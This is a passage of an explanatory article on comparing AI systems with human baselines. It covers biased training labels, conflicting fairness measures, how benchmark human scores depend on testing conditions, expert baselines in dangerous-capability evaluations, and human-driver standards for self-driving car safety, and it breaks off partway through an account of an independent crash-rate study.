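# Comparing AI systems with people, and how biased human data biases models

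## Why AI systems are compared with people

People often judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system by comparing it with the humans who do the same work. A company that sells software for reading X-rays, ranking job applicants or predicting who will miss a court date will want to show that the software does at least as well as radiologists, recruiters or judges. Critics and regulators also ask whether it treats men and women, or different racial groups, at least as evenly as those professionals do. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a task. Human baselines are a problem because the same people usually supply the examples from which the system learns, so their mistakes can end up in both the system and its test.

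By 1979, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London had written a program to choose applicants for interview, modelled on the choices of the admissions staff. Its scores correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings. It also gave women and people from racial minorities a lower chance of an interview, regardless of their academic record. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, blamed the panel, saying the program was "merely reflecting" a bias that already existed.

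The program closely matched the panel's gradings. Comparing it with those gradings could not have revealed its bias, because they contained the same bias. Finding the bias required comparing applicants of different sex or origin who had similar academic records.

### Reasons to compare

A model's test score means little by itself. A score of 60% on a test of laboratory problems would be alarming if specialists scored 40%, but reassuring if they scored 95%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, therefore calls on developers to state how many people took the test, how they scored, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers with no human baseline have to explain why and justify the reference point they use instead. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of papers that introduce tests for language models, counted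 146 papers with a human baseline and 305 without.

The comparison also shows what would happen without the system. A court that drops a risk score goes back to the unaided judgement of its judges, which has errors of its own. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) is mostly about the harm that risk scores can do, but it ends by warning against abandoning them over bad headlines, since a large literature finds them more accurate than professional judgement. Human bias is also harder to see. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, argues that the ambiguity of human decisions often keeps the legal system from knowing whether anyone discriminated, and that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect if the law requires the right safeguards. For example, an auditor can run one application through a program twice, changing only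 the name, but can't do the same test with a recruiter, who would remember the first copy.

The law is another reason for the comparison, because it already places duties on the people whose work the software takes over. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 failed applications to employers that used its screening platform. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the suit go forward. Lin found that the federal anti-discrimination statutes do not distinguish between delegating a hiring function to software and delegating it to an outside person. The ruling decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could support a claim. Workday denies them, and in ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* a spokesperson said that its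 tools make no hiring decisions and that customers keep full control.

Meanwhile, federal enforcement has weakened. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), an executive order in April 2025 directed US agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which concern practices that look neutral but harm one group more than others. The text of Title VII, the main employment discrimination statute, has not changed.

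A system can match human decisions and still breach a legal duty. The St George's program closely matched the panel, but the Commission for Racial Equality, then the British enforcement body, still found the school guilty of discrimination. According to Hansard (1988), the record of the UK Parliament, the school accepted that the bias was proven and revised its admissions procedures.

### Objections

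People may be a poor standard for AI systems, because a model could do better than biased or inconsistent judges and still be bad. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, collects experiments in which judges gave weight to irrelevant starting figures or favoured their own group. It also cites studies of asylum cases that found extreme differences between judges who were assigned cases at random.

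Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, makes the point with hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed audits for bias, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders check whether its products predict job performance. When journalists tested one tool that scores video interviews, the same video scored much higher after they edited a bookshelf into the background. Such a tool could give every group the same average score and still be useless for predicting job performance. Narayanan suggests that employers may tolerate this partly because ordinary interviews work badly too. He also argues that comparing groups leaves out larger questions, such as whether a state should lock anyone up for a crime it merely predicts.

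A different objection concerns scale. A biased recruiter affects only the applicants they review, while one model can repeat the same error at every company that uses it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines the extreme case, in which a single algorithm makes all the decisions of a certain type. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a good candidate 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same candidate is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same model, the chance is 20%, because whenever the model wrongly rejects a candidate, all ten employers do. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so comparing averages with a human baseline would miss the difference.

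Using different models may help less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors tend to be correlated. Individual employers also have little reason to worry about this. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to every decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent evaluators would.

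The strength of the objection depends on which people the model is compared with. Recruiters who share a prejudice also make correlated errors, and a model that makes far fewer errors might be worth using even if its decisions are less varied. Still, a single fault could affect a very large number of applications. Chang reports that Workday disclosed that about 1.1 billion applications were processed in the period at issue in the Mobley case.

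### Three questions about a system

Much confusion comes from running together three questions that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate:

- Does the model predict well?
- Does it predict better than people?
- Do people decide better when they have it?

A model can predict well and still do worse than people, because people have information that it lacks. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account, a court's risk model uses recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. A judge has those facts and also sees things that nobody recorded, such as a sign of remorse or a gang tattoo. But noise, such as the defendant's manner or the judge's own fatigue, can also affect the judge's decision. Testing the model alone cannot show whether the extra information outweighs the noise. In one review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of ranking,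 the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to offend or miss court has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5. The tools therefore predict better than chance, but studies comparing algorithms with people have given mixed results.

A model that outperforms people may still not help them make better decisions. A judge, for example, may accept the model's advice only when it matches what the judge would have done, and override it when it would have prevented a mistake. In the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without the score. Conversely, a model that is weaker than a judge overall might still improve the judge's decisions if it catches cases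 the judge tends to miss and the judge can tell when to follow its advice.

The same separation applies outside the courts. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares gender fairness in recruitment when people alone match CVs to jobs, when AI does, and when the two work together. It notes that such comparisons are still rare. It also cites an earlier experiment in which people chose from lists of candidates that an AI system had balanced by gender. Balancing the lists reduced bias in some professions, but bias persisted in others where the people choosing had strong preferences.

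### Labels, base rates and errors

A label is the recorded answer or outcome that developers train a model to predict. A reference standard is the set of answers that testers treat as correct when they score people and models. Many researchers call it ground truth. The labels and the reference standard often come from the same source, as they did in effect at St George's.

Suppose a system that flags defendants likely to miss their court date has assessed 1,000 people in each of two groups.

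| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court, flagged (true positives) | 300 | 120 |
| Missed court, not flagged (false negatives) | 200 | 80 |
| Attended, flagged (false positives) | 100 | 40 |
| Attended, not flagged (true negatives) | 400 | 760 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome. In group A, 500 of the 1,000 people missed court, a base rate of 50%. In group B, 200 of the 1,000 did, a base rate of 20%. The false negative rate is the share of people who missed court whom the system failed to flag. It is 40% in both groups, 200 of 500 in group A and 80 of 200 in group B. The true positive rate is the share of people who missed court whom the system did flag, which is 60% in both. The false positive rate is the share of people who attended court whom the system flagged. It is 20% in group A (100 of 500) and 5% in group B (40 of 800).

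Accuracy, the share of all cases that the system gets right, can hide most of this. It is 70% in group A and 88% in group B, though a system that flagged nobody would score 80% in group B. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a starker example, in which fewer than 5% of people reoffend, so a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

Most real systems produce a probability, and someone then picks the threshold above which a case counts as high risk. A lower threshold misses fewer true cases and wrongly flags more people. Where the threshold should lie depends on which mistake is worse, so no fact about the model determines it.

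Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the outcome occurs, so about 30% of cases with a stated risk of 30% should turn out positive. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people for whom the flag was right, which here is 75% in both groups (300 of 400, and 120 of 160). Equal positive predictive values do not guarantee calibration. Among people the system did not flag, a third of group A missed court but under a tenth of group B did, so treating "not flagged" as one fixed level of risk would be badly calibrated.

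### Why fairness depends on the measure

Whether the system in the table is fair depends on the measure. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the system flags the same share of the people in each group who will miss court. But among people who would have attended, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

Better engineering could shrink this gap, but as long as the base rates differ and the system makes mistakes, no adjustment can make all these measures equal. The reason is a formula that Chouldechova derives from the four counts. Write *p* for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. In a group of *N* people there are TPR × *p* × *N* true positives and FPR × (1 − *p*) × *N* false positives. The definition of PPV fixes the ratio of false to true positives at (1 −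 PPV)/PPV. Putting these together gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

If PPV is 75% and TPR is 60% for both groups, the false positive rate is 1 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 20% for group A, whose base rate is 50%, and 1/4 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 5% for group B, whose base rate is 20%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates the result that this conflict between measures disappears only when the base rates are equal or the classifier is perfect. The long dispute over COMPAS, an American risk score, was largely between people who had picked different measures from this formula.

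The reliability of flags, the false positive rate and the true positive rate can't all be equal across the two groups, and the table shows the effects of each choice. One could keep the flags 75% reliable and force group A's false positive rate down to 5%. The formula then requires a true positive rate of 15%, so the system would find 75 of the 500 people in group A who miss court, instead of 300. One could instead hold the true positive rate at 60% and let group B's false positive rate rise to 20%. The system would then wrongly flag 160 people in group B, up from 40, only 43% of the flags there would be right, and nobody in group A would be better off. Chouldechova thinks it may be best in some settings to let the reliability of flags differ between groups, and finds that in real data even small differences in reliability leave much more room to adjust the error rates.

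Which measure should take priority depends on what happens to the people flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to further review, and equal false positive rates for detention, because each false positive is a person wrongly detained. For a clinical score that doctors interpret using a single threshold, it suggests calibration.

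*Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, disputes the middle item, arguing that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) objects on practical grounds that the rate depends on who else is in the group. If 200 people who pose no risk and are never flagged join group A, its false positive rate drops from 20% to 14%, although the same 100 people are still wrongly flagged. Calibration also has a weakness, because a system that gave everyone in group A a risk of 50% and everyone in group B a risk of 20% would be perfectly calibrated while judging each person by group alone. These objections seem right in that no single rate can show that a system is fair. A large gap in false positive rates is still a good reason to look closer, which is close to Narayanan's view that such measures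 are "at best diagnostics".

The formula also holds for people. A judge whose predictions were equally reliable for both groups, and who caught the same share of true cases in each, would have unequal false positive rates, just as the software does. A critic who faults a model for this gap therefore needs to measure the judge the same way before concluding that the model is less fair.

### Wrong records and accurate ones

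All these calculations assume that the records are correct. Label bias is error in the labels that is larger for one group or works against it. Chouldechova suggests that data on reoffending may have this bias, since the records include only the offenders whom police caught. In the FBI figures the paper cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups reoffend. If police catch 80% of the offenders in the first group and 40% in the second, the records will show base rates of 16% and 8%. A model trained on those records would rate the first group as twice as risky as the second, and a tester using the same records would find the model well calibrated.

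Historical bias is past unequal treatment or conditions that accurate records still reflect. Narayanan mentions credit as an example. If some groups have had much more difficulty getting well-paid jobs, a lender that looks only at income and employment will reject them more often, even if every figure on the application is correct, so better record-keeping would not help. Someone has to decide how far a lender should compensate for unequal access to those jobs, and Narayanan is right that this is as much a political question as a technical one.

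The St George's case could count as either label bias or historical bias, depending on what the school wanted the program to predict. If the panel's gradings were meant to show how good a student each applicant would make, they were wrong about women and minorities, which is label bias. If they were meant only to record what the panel decided, they were accurate, and the bias in them is historical. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses the case to illustrate training data that consist of discriminatory human decisions, as distinct from data that sample some groups badly.

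## Measuring human performance on a test

Comparing a language or image model with people usually requires giving people the same test, whereas driving already has a human baseline in crash rates on public roads. Whoever runs the test must choose the people, decide how much to pay them and how long to give them, and combine their answers into a single score. Each of these choices can raise or lower the human score by several points, which is often enough to change whether the model or people score higher.

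### Choosing the people

*How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares a model with contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. For each task, it compares the model's score with the average for all contestants and the average for gold medallists, who are roughly the top twelfth. Both groups program far better than most adults, so comparing a model with either average doesn't support claims about people in general.

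Researchers often recruit large groups of participants through Prolific, an online marketplace for paid studies. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) drew its 424 participants from a pool with experience in testing AI models, and admitted only people who had had at least 80% of their earlier work approved. This screening makes careless answers less likely, but the resulting score measures the performance of experienced online workers rather than the general public.

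Researchers who use a broader sample must still decide whom to include. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, because real-world work relies on abilities people develop through education. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, use the whole world population as their reference. They acknowledge that this includes babies and people with cognitive decline, which can make "human level" easier to reach. The same answers could therefore place a model above the human median under one definition and below it under the other.

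The right sample of people depends on what the comparison is for. If a hospital is deciding whether to buy software that reads X-rays, the relevant people are the radiologists who would otherwise read them, and the score of a representative adult is useless for that decision.

### Motivation, time and tools

People who don't care about a test will do badly on it. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of how studies of human-AI decisions pay participants, found that most bonuses depend on performance, usually accuracy. Other studies pay for finishing, or award bonuses partly by lottery. *M3-BENCH* (2026) compares models with 50 people on 24 games of cooperation and conflict. It pays participants by the hour, and lists this as a limitation in cases where they get no bonus for playing well.

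Bonuses can also backfire. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark in which people and models solve detective cases, paid double to the winner of each case. The paper suggests that players who saw little chance of winning may have stopped trying. It also found that slower players scored higher. Spending 75 minutes on a case instead of 50 was associated with a score 0.60 higher, when the average score was only 1.43. The extra time may have helped, or the better players may have been more patient. If the time helped, a strict limit would have lowered the human score and made the models look better by comparison.

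Tests also differ in which tools they let people use. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants could search the internet and consult AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone, so the "human" score was partly the score of people using AI. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of simple tasks, allowed participants only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, with no calculators or web search, because the models had no tools either.

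In the programming comparison, contestants had five hours a day for three tasks and could submit solutions repeatedly, keeping their best result on each part of a task. The model had one submission, so a score of 60 from the model does not reflect the same ability as a 60 from a contestant.

Burnell and colleagues want people and models to be tested under identical conditions, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. This is a sensible default for a scientific comparison, but it can mislead an employer, who needs to know how well each performs in the actual job, where staff have calculators and colleagues.

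### Which questions, and how to score the answers

Testing experts is expensive, so developers sometimes give people a shortened test, or only the questions in their own field. These choices can change how a model compares with people. In an invented example in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, fifteen experts average 62% on a biology test, but the microbiologists among them average 71% on questions about modifying pathogens. A model that got 65% on every topic would score above the experts' overall average but below the microbiologists' average on those questions.

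The answer format can also hide differences. On the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions ask for help with laboratory problems, OpenAI's models o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick a single answer. When they had to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier format may have been close to its ceiling. A human score from one format can't serve as the baseline for a model tested in the other.

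Scores also depend on the answer key, since an error in the key causes correct answers to be marked wrong. Kelly and colleagues had a reviewer examine every human answer that differed from their key. The reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 answers to human error and the other four to a flawed question or key. This check is harder on subjective tasks, where even the annotators who write the key may disagree.

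### Average, best person or majority vote

Suppose ten experts take the test on which the model scored 85%. Their average is 80%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 points.

The model scores above the experts' average. If expert scores follow a bell curve, it would beat about 69% of experts. But the best of ten such experts would typically score about 95%, which is higher than the model's score. Burnell and colleagues prefer to report the percentage of people a system outperforms, partly because it is hard to put a margin of error on a maximum. The top scorer in a small group may also have been lucky.

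A majority vote is a higher standard than the average individual's score. If five people answer a two-option question, each with an 80% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. A model with 85% accuracy would then score higher than the typical individual but lower than the group.

People's mistakes are often not independent, which makes voting less effective. When Kelly and colleagues asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty, so a majority vote would have been wrong too. The fair summary of human performance again depends on whether the alternative to the model is one doctor working alone or a panel.

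### How sure the comparison is

Ten other experts would have produced a different average. The standard error, which estimates how much the average would vary from one group of ten to another, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. For a group of ten, the 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors either side of the average:

$$80 \pm 2.26 \times \frac{10}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 80 \pm 7.2$$

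The interval runs from about 73% to 87%. The model's 85% lies inside it, so the test has not shown either that the model beats experts of this kind on average or that they are equal. With the same average and spread, about 18 experts would have narrowed the interval enough to exclude 85%.

The model's score is also uncertain. On a test of 100 questions drawn from a larger pool of similar ones, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 points in either direction. Comparing people and the model question by question on the same test removes some of this noise, because a hard question tends to lower both scores.

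A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the experts were tired or came from the wrong field, recruiting a thousand more like them would narrow the interval but leave the estimate wrong.

### HumanVQA: one test under four conditions

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much testing conditions alone can change a human score. They first audited 101 reports that introduced benchmarks in which a person or a model answers a question about a picture. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit, and only one stated the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that the original studies may have been careful, but nobody can tell from the reports.

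They then took 96 questions from each of ten benchmarks, 960 in all, and cut each question to two answer options so that guessing would score 50% on every benchmark. Of the 153 participants, 100 took part online, 20 took part in a laboratory, and another 33 answered a subset of 192 questions with the original two to five options. In the main experiment, each picture appeared either for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short for the eyes to move, or for as long as the participant wanted. The question appeared either only after the picture or both before and after it. The online participants scored as follows.

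| Condition | Picture shown for | Question first shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | after the picture | 66.9% |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | before the picture | 68.7% |
| Free viewing | as long as wanted | after the picture | 75.8% |
| Guided search | as long as wanted | before the picture | 81.0% |

The gap between the lowest and highest conditions was 14 points overall and reached 24 points on one benchmark, RealWorldQA. Kang and colleagues also gave the questions to 20 models. Thirteen beat the people who glimpsed the pictures, but only six beat those who did a guided search. Whether the other seven of those thirteen were better than people depended on details that almost none of the 101 reports gave.

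The fall from 13 to 6 comes from an extreme contrast, since few benchmark builders would give people only 80 milliseconds. It also depends on which models the researchers picked. Six of the 20 models only match pictures with texts, and they scored between 57% and 64%. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5% and beat people in every condition. The choice of conditions therefore matters most for models that are already close to the human score.

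More ordinary choices still had large effects. Showing the question first raised human accuracy by 5.2 points when people could look as long as they wanted. Restoring the original answer options lowered accuracy by 16 to 21 points, partly because guesses were less likely to be right.

Three of the ten benchmarks each had a single published human score, which Kang and colleagues compared with their own guided-search results. For Winoground, which tests whether a caption fits a picture, the published 89.5% was close to their 87.5%. They could not reproduce the other two scores. For MMVP, a test of basic visual perception, the published score was 95.7%, and theirs was 82.5%. For V\*, which asks about small details in large pictures, the published score was 98.95%, and theirs was 60.6%.

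These comparisons are approximate because the published scores cover each full benchmark in its original format, while Kang and colleagues used 96 questions with two options. They also say that the benchmarks' creators meant only to show that people could do the tasks. On V\*, the participants may have been unable to make out the details on a fixed-size screen without zooming in. The 60.6% is therefore a poor guide to how well people could do with a magnifier, and the published 98.95% to how well they can do without one.

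For that reason Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as a standard reference and warn against treating it as a human ceiling. They also recommend giving people and models the same questions, options and scoring, and letting people zoom where detail matters. Their data are limited because only four to nine online participants answered each question in each condition, all were adults fluent in English, and none of the questions were open-ended. The 95% interval for guided search is narrow, from 79.4% to 82.5%, but it applies only to that procedure, and another reasonable procedure could produce a score well outside it.

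### A scale for the whole world

Because each benchmark has its own questions and its own human sample, 85% on one test can't be compared with 85% on another. Romero and colleagues try to solve this by rating each question by how many people in the world could answer it. If a share *p* of the world's population would succeed, the question's difficulty level is

$$L = -\log_B(p)$$

With a base *B* of 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, and one in a thousand can answer a question at level 3. If this scale worked, "level 3 in reasoning" would mean the same thing on any test.

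Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so the researchers had to estimate *p*. They began with questions that large groups had already answered. In one, from the international PISA tests of 15-year-olds, students had to work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% succeeded. The researchers gave a language model the question, a description of the students and their success rate. They asked it to estimate what share of the world's population would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and other differences.

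The researchers checked the method on data where they already knew the answer. They gave language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as the younger participants, and asked them to predict the full sample's rate. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning puzzles, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 points on average. The subgroup's rate alone would have been off by almost 7 points.

The method did much worse on TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science. Its predictions were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true rates was only about 0.5 to 0.7. The unchanged subgroup rates had a correlation of about 0.83, so on that measure the language models made the estimates worse.

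The failure on TIMSS matters more than the success on ICAR, because the world population resembles the TIMSS sample more closely. About three quarters of the people in the original ICAR study lived in the United States. The check was also easier than the real task, since each subgroup was part of the sample whose rate the model had to predict. Romero and colleagues report that errors grew with cultural distance, and warn that language models have Western and English-speaking biases. The model meant to correct the bias of a narrow human sample could therefore reintroduce it, and no worldwide data exist to reveal the error.

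The levels are not yet comparable across abilities. When the researchers fitted a separate base for each ability, the base was about 32 for task length, 17 for attention and close to 1 for comprehension. With a base close to 1, moving up a level hardly changes how many people succeed. For now, a description of who took a test is more useful than an estimated score for humanity.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

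Most benchmarks count how often a model is right on a single try. Someone who relies on a model for routine work also needs to know whether it will be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* tests this with 136 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Each task comes in four closely related versions, making 544 questions.

Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times on each of 18 models. If a model got *c* of the six right, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct is

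$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

This is 1 for a model that was right all six times, 1/3 for one that was right five times, and 1/15 for one that was right four times. Multiplying the results for the four versions gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Small differences between models grew on the stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 97.8% to 92.4%, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%.

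The study did not test whether people are more reliable than the models. Four people attempted one version of each task, once each, and were right 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the best models' accuracy on a single try. If a person had an independent 9.2% chance of making a mistake on every attempt, they would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. People's real consistency could be far higher, because their mistakes may cluster on a few tasks. The models' mistakes do cluster. GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored about 70% if its errors were independent, but it scored 92.4%.

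Task selection also favoured people. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a test panel had failed it, and kept a task only if at least three of the four people had solved it. On the 315 candidate tasks, people scored 80.3%, ten points lower than on the final set. The test is good evidence that models still fail at some things most people find easy, but can't show how often they fail in everyday use.

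The mix of questions also affects the comparison, so a tester could favor people or models by changing the share of each kind. On the candidate tasks, people did best on pictures (84%) and worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%), which they had to do without a calculator. On the final tasks, the models showed the opposite pattern, scoring 98% on the mathematical ones and 83% on pictures.

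### Experts in tests of dangerous abilities

AI companies test whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and often compare the models' scores with those of human experts. If a model scores well below experts, that is some reason to rule out a serious risk. Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. This comparison is far more informative than showing that the model improved on its predecessor.

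Their addition also shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. On the virology test, the experts answered the harder version, which required them to find every correct option, while Gemini only had to pick one. Reed and colleagues disclose this mismatch, which favours the model.

STREAM lists what developers should report so that readers can spot such problems. At a minimum, they should give the experts' fields and their education or experience, the time allowed, and the resources available, such as internet access. For full credit, they must also describe how they recruited and motivated the experts, how long a typical question took, and how uncertain the human score is. They should disclose likely sources of bias, such as recruiting everyone from one research group, and any signs that participants were not trying. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for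 a bad baseline by describing it completely.

A weak human baseline makes an AI system look better by comparison. This benefits a company selling a diagnostic tool, but in a weapons test it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Comparing the model only with the world's leading specialists could instead make a dangerous model look safe.

STREAM accepts the lack of a human baseline when collecting one would be illegal or too expensive, or when models have already far surpassed experts. Developers can then use thresholds set by a panel of experts, or another model's score. STREAM warns that comparing models only with one another has a ratchet effect, in which each new model may look only slightly more capable than the last while the absolute level of capability becomes alarming.

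Even a perfect expert baseline only compares a model working alone with an expert working alone, but the main worry is an inexperienced person working with a model. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that tests for misuse essentially test a person and a model as a team, and that looking only at the model would greatly underestimate the risk. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers both benchmarks and "human uplift studies", which measure how much better people do with a model than without one.

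The comparison can also err in the other direction, because a model can beat experts on a written test without making beginners much better at laboratory work. By 2025, leading models outperformed experts on several biology benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory, some with help from such models. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Today's models are stronger, so the result may not hold for them.

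## Human drivers and doctors as the standard for safety

Comparison with people can decide whether a self-driving car or medical software is allowed into use, whereas companies rarely hold back a language model because it scores worse than people on a benchmark. Regulators then have to decide how to measure whether a product is "as safe as a person" and which person to compare it with.

### What the law asks of an automated car

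The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without the vehicles, and to make the vehicles' safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport consulted on ten draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The scheme is not running yet. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the consultation's closing date was 9 September 2026, and full implementation should follow in the second half of 2027.

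The draft sets no numerical target, such as 50% fewer collisions than human drivers. The department argues that British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets one, and that collision statistics would arrive after the minister had to decide. Assessors would instead check behaviour, such as whether the car anticipates hazards and keeps to the speed limit. They can do this before launch, but the method assumes that a car that drives like a careful person will crash as rarely as one. An automated car can fail in ways that no careful person would, so crash data will still matter after launch.

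UN Regulation 157, which has covered automated lane-keeping systems since 2021, comes closer to setting a numerical standard. Where the regulation has no more specific rule, the system must keep the risk of a collision at least as low as "a competent and careful human driver" could. An annex provides two computer models of this driver, which help assessors identify the crashes a person could have prevented.

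*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how the simulated driver in the first model responds when a slower car cuts in from the next lane. The driver notices the other car once it is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away, and reaches full deceleration of 7.6 m/s² after a further 0.6 seconds.

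Suppose the automated car is travelling 10 metres per second (36 km/h) faster than the car cutting in. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres while the modelled driver reacts, 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, and 3.9 metres while the car loses the remaining speed difference, so the modelled driver needs about 21 metres. That driver would avoid the crash if the gap were 25 metres, so an automated car should too, but a crash with a gap of 15 metres would count as unpreventable.

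Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 real near-crashes, all of which the human drivers had avoided. They replaced each driver's reaction in the recording with a model's braking. The first model generally braked later than the people had, and crashed in three cases. The second braked much earlier and seemed overly careful. The comparison favored the human drivers, because a set of near-crashes excludes the cases in which the human crashed. Even so, it is doubtful that the first model represents a competent driver, since it crashed in situations where ordinary volunteers did not.

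In June 2026 the UN adopted a broader regulation on automated driving. UN News (2026) expected it to enter into force in about a month, while the British consultation, written shortly before the vote, had expected early 2027. The new regulation also uses the competent and careful driver as its standard. A working paper, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers explain how they define that driver, and does not presume that any one approach is better. Two companies could therefore meet the same legal standard while defining the driver differently.

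### Comparing crash rates

In the United States, much of the evidence comes from cars already on the road. Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the federal road safety agency. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that these reports can't show risk by themselves, because a company whose cars drive more miles will have more crashes to report. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its mileage. Most of its rivals publish little or none, so the comparisons below don't apply to them.

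Waymo produces its own comparison and updates it regularly. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 crashes involving any reported injury per million miles, or a little over 180 in total, including crashes that were another driver's fault.

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where its cars drive, excluding freeways. Crash rates vary within a county, so it gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles per mile with a national count of crashes per mile would make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

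People also fail to report many crashes. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so dividing the recorded number by 0.68 corrects for the missing ones. The corrected human rate is 3.77 per million miles, and Waymo's rate is 82% lower. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

Assuming the human rate is exact, the number of Waymo crashes gives a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 85% for the reduction. For crashes with a serious injury or death, Waymo reports a 95% reduction, which works out to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the interval under the same assumption is wider, from about 85% to 99%.

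### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). To account for unreported crashes, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger removed minor crashes from the automated total rather than adding missing ones to the human total. They read the company's account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the car.

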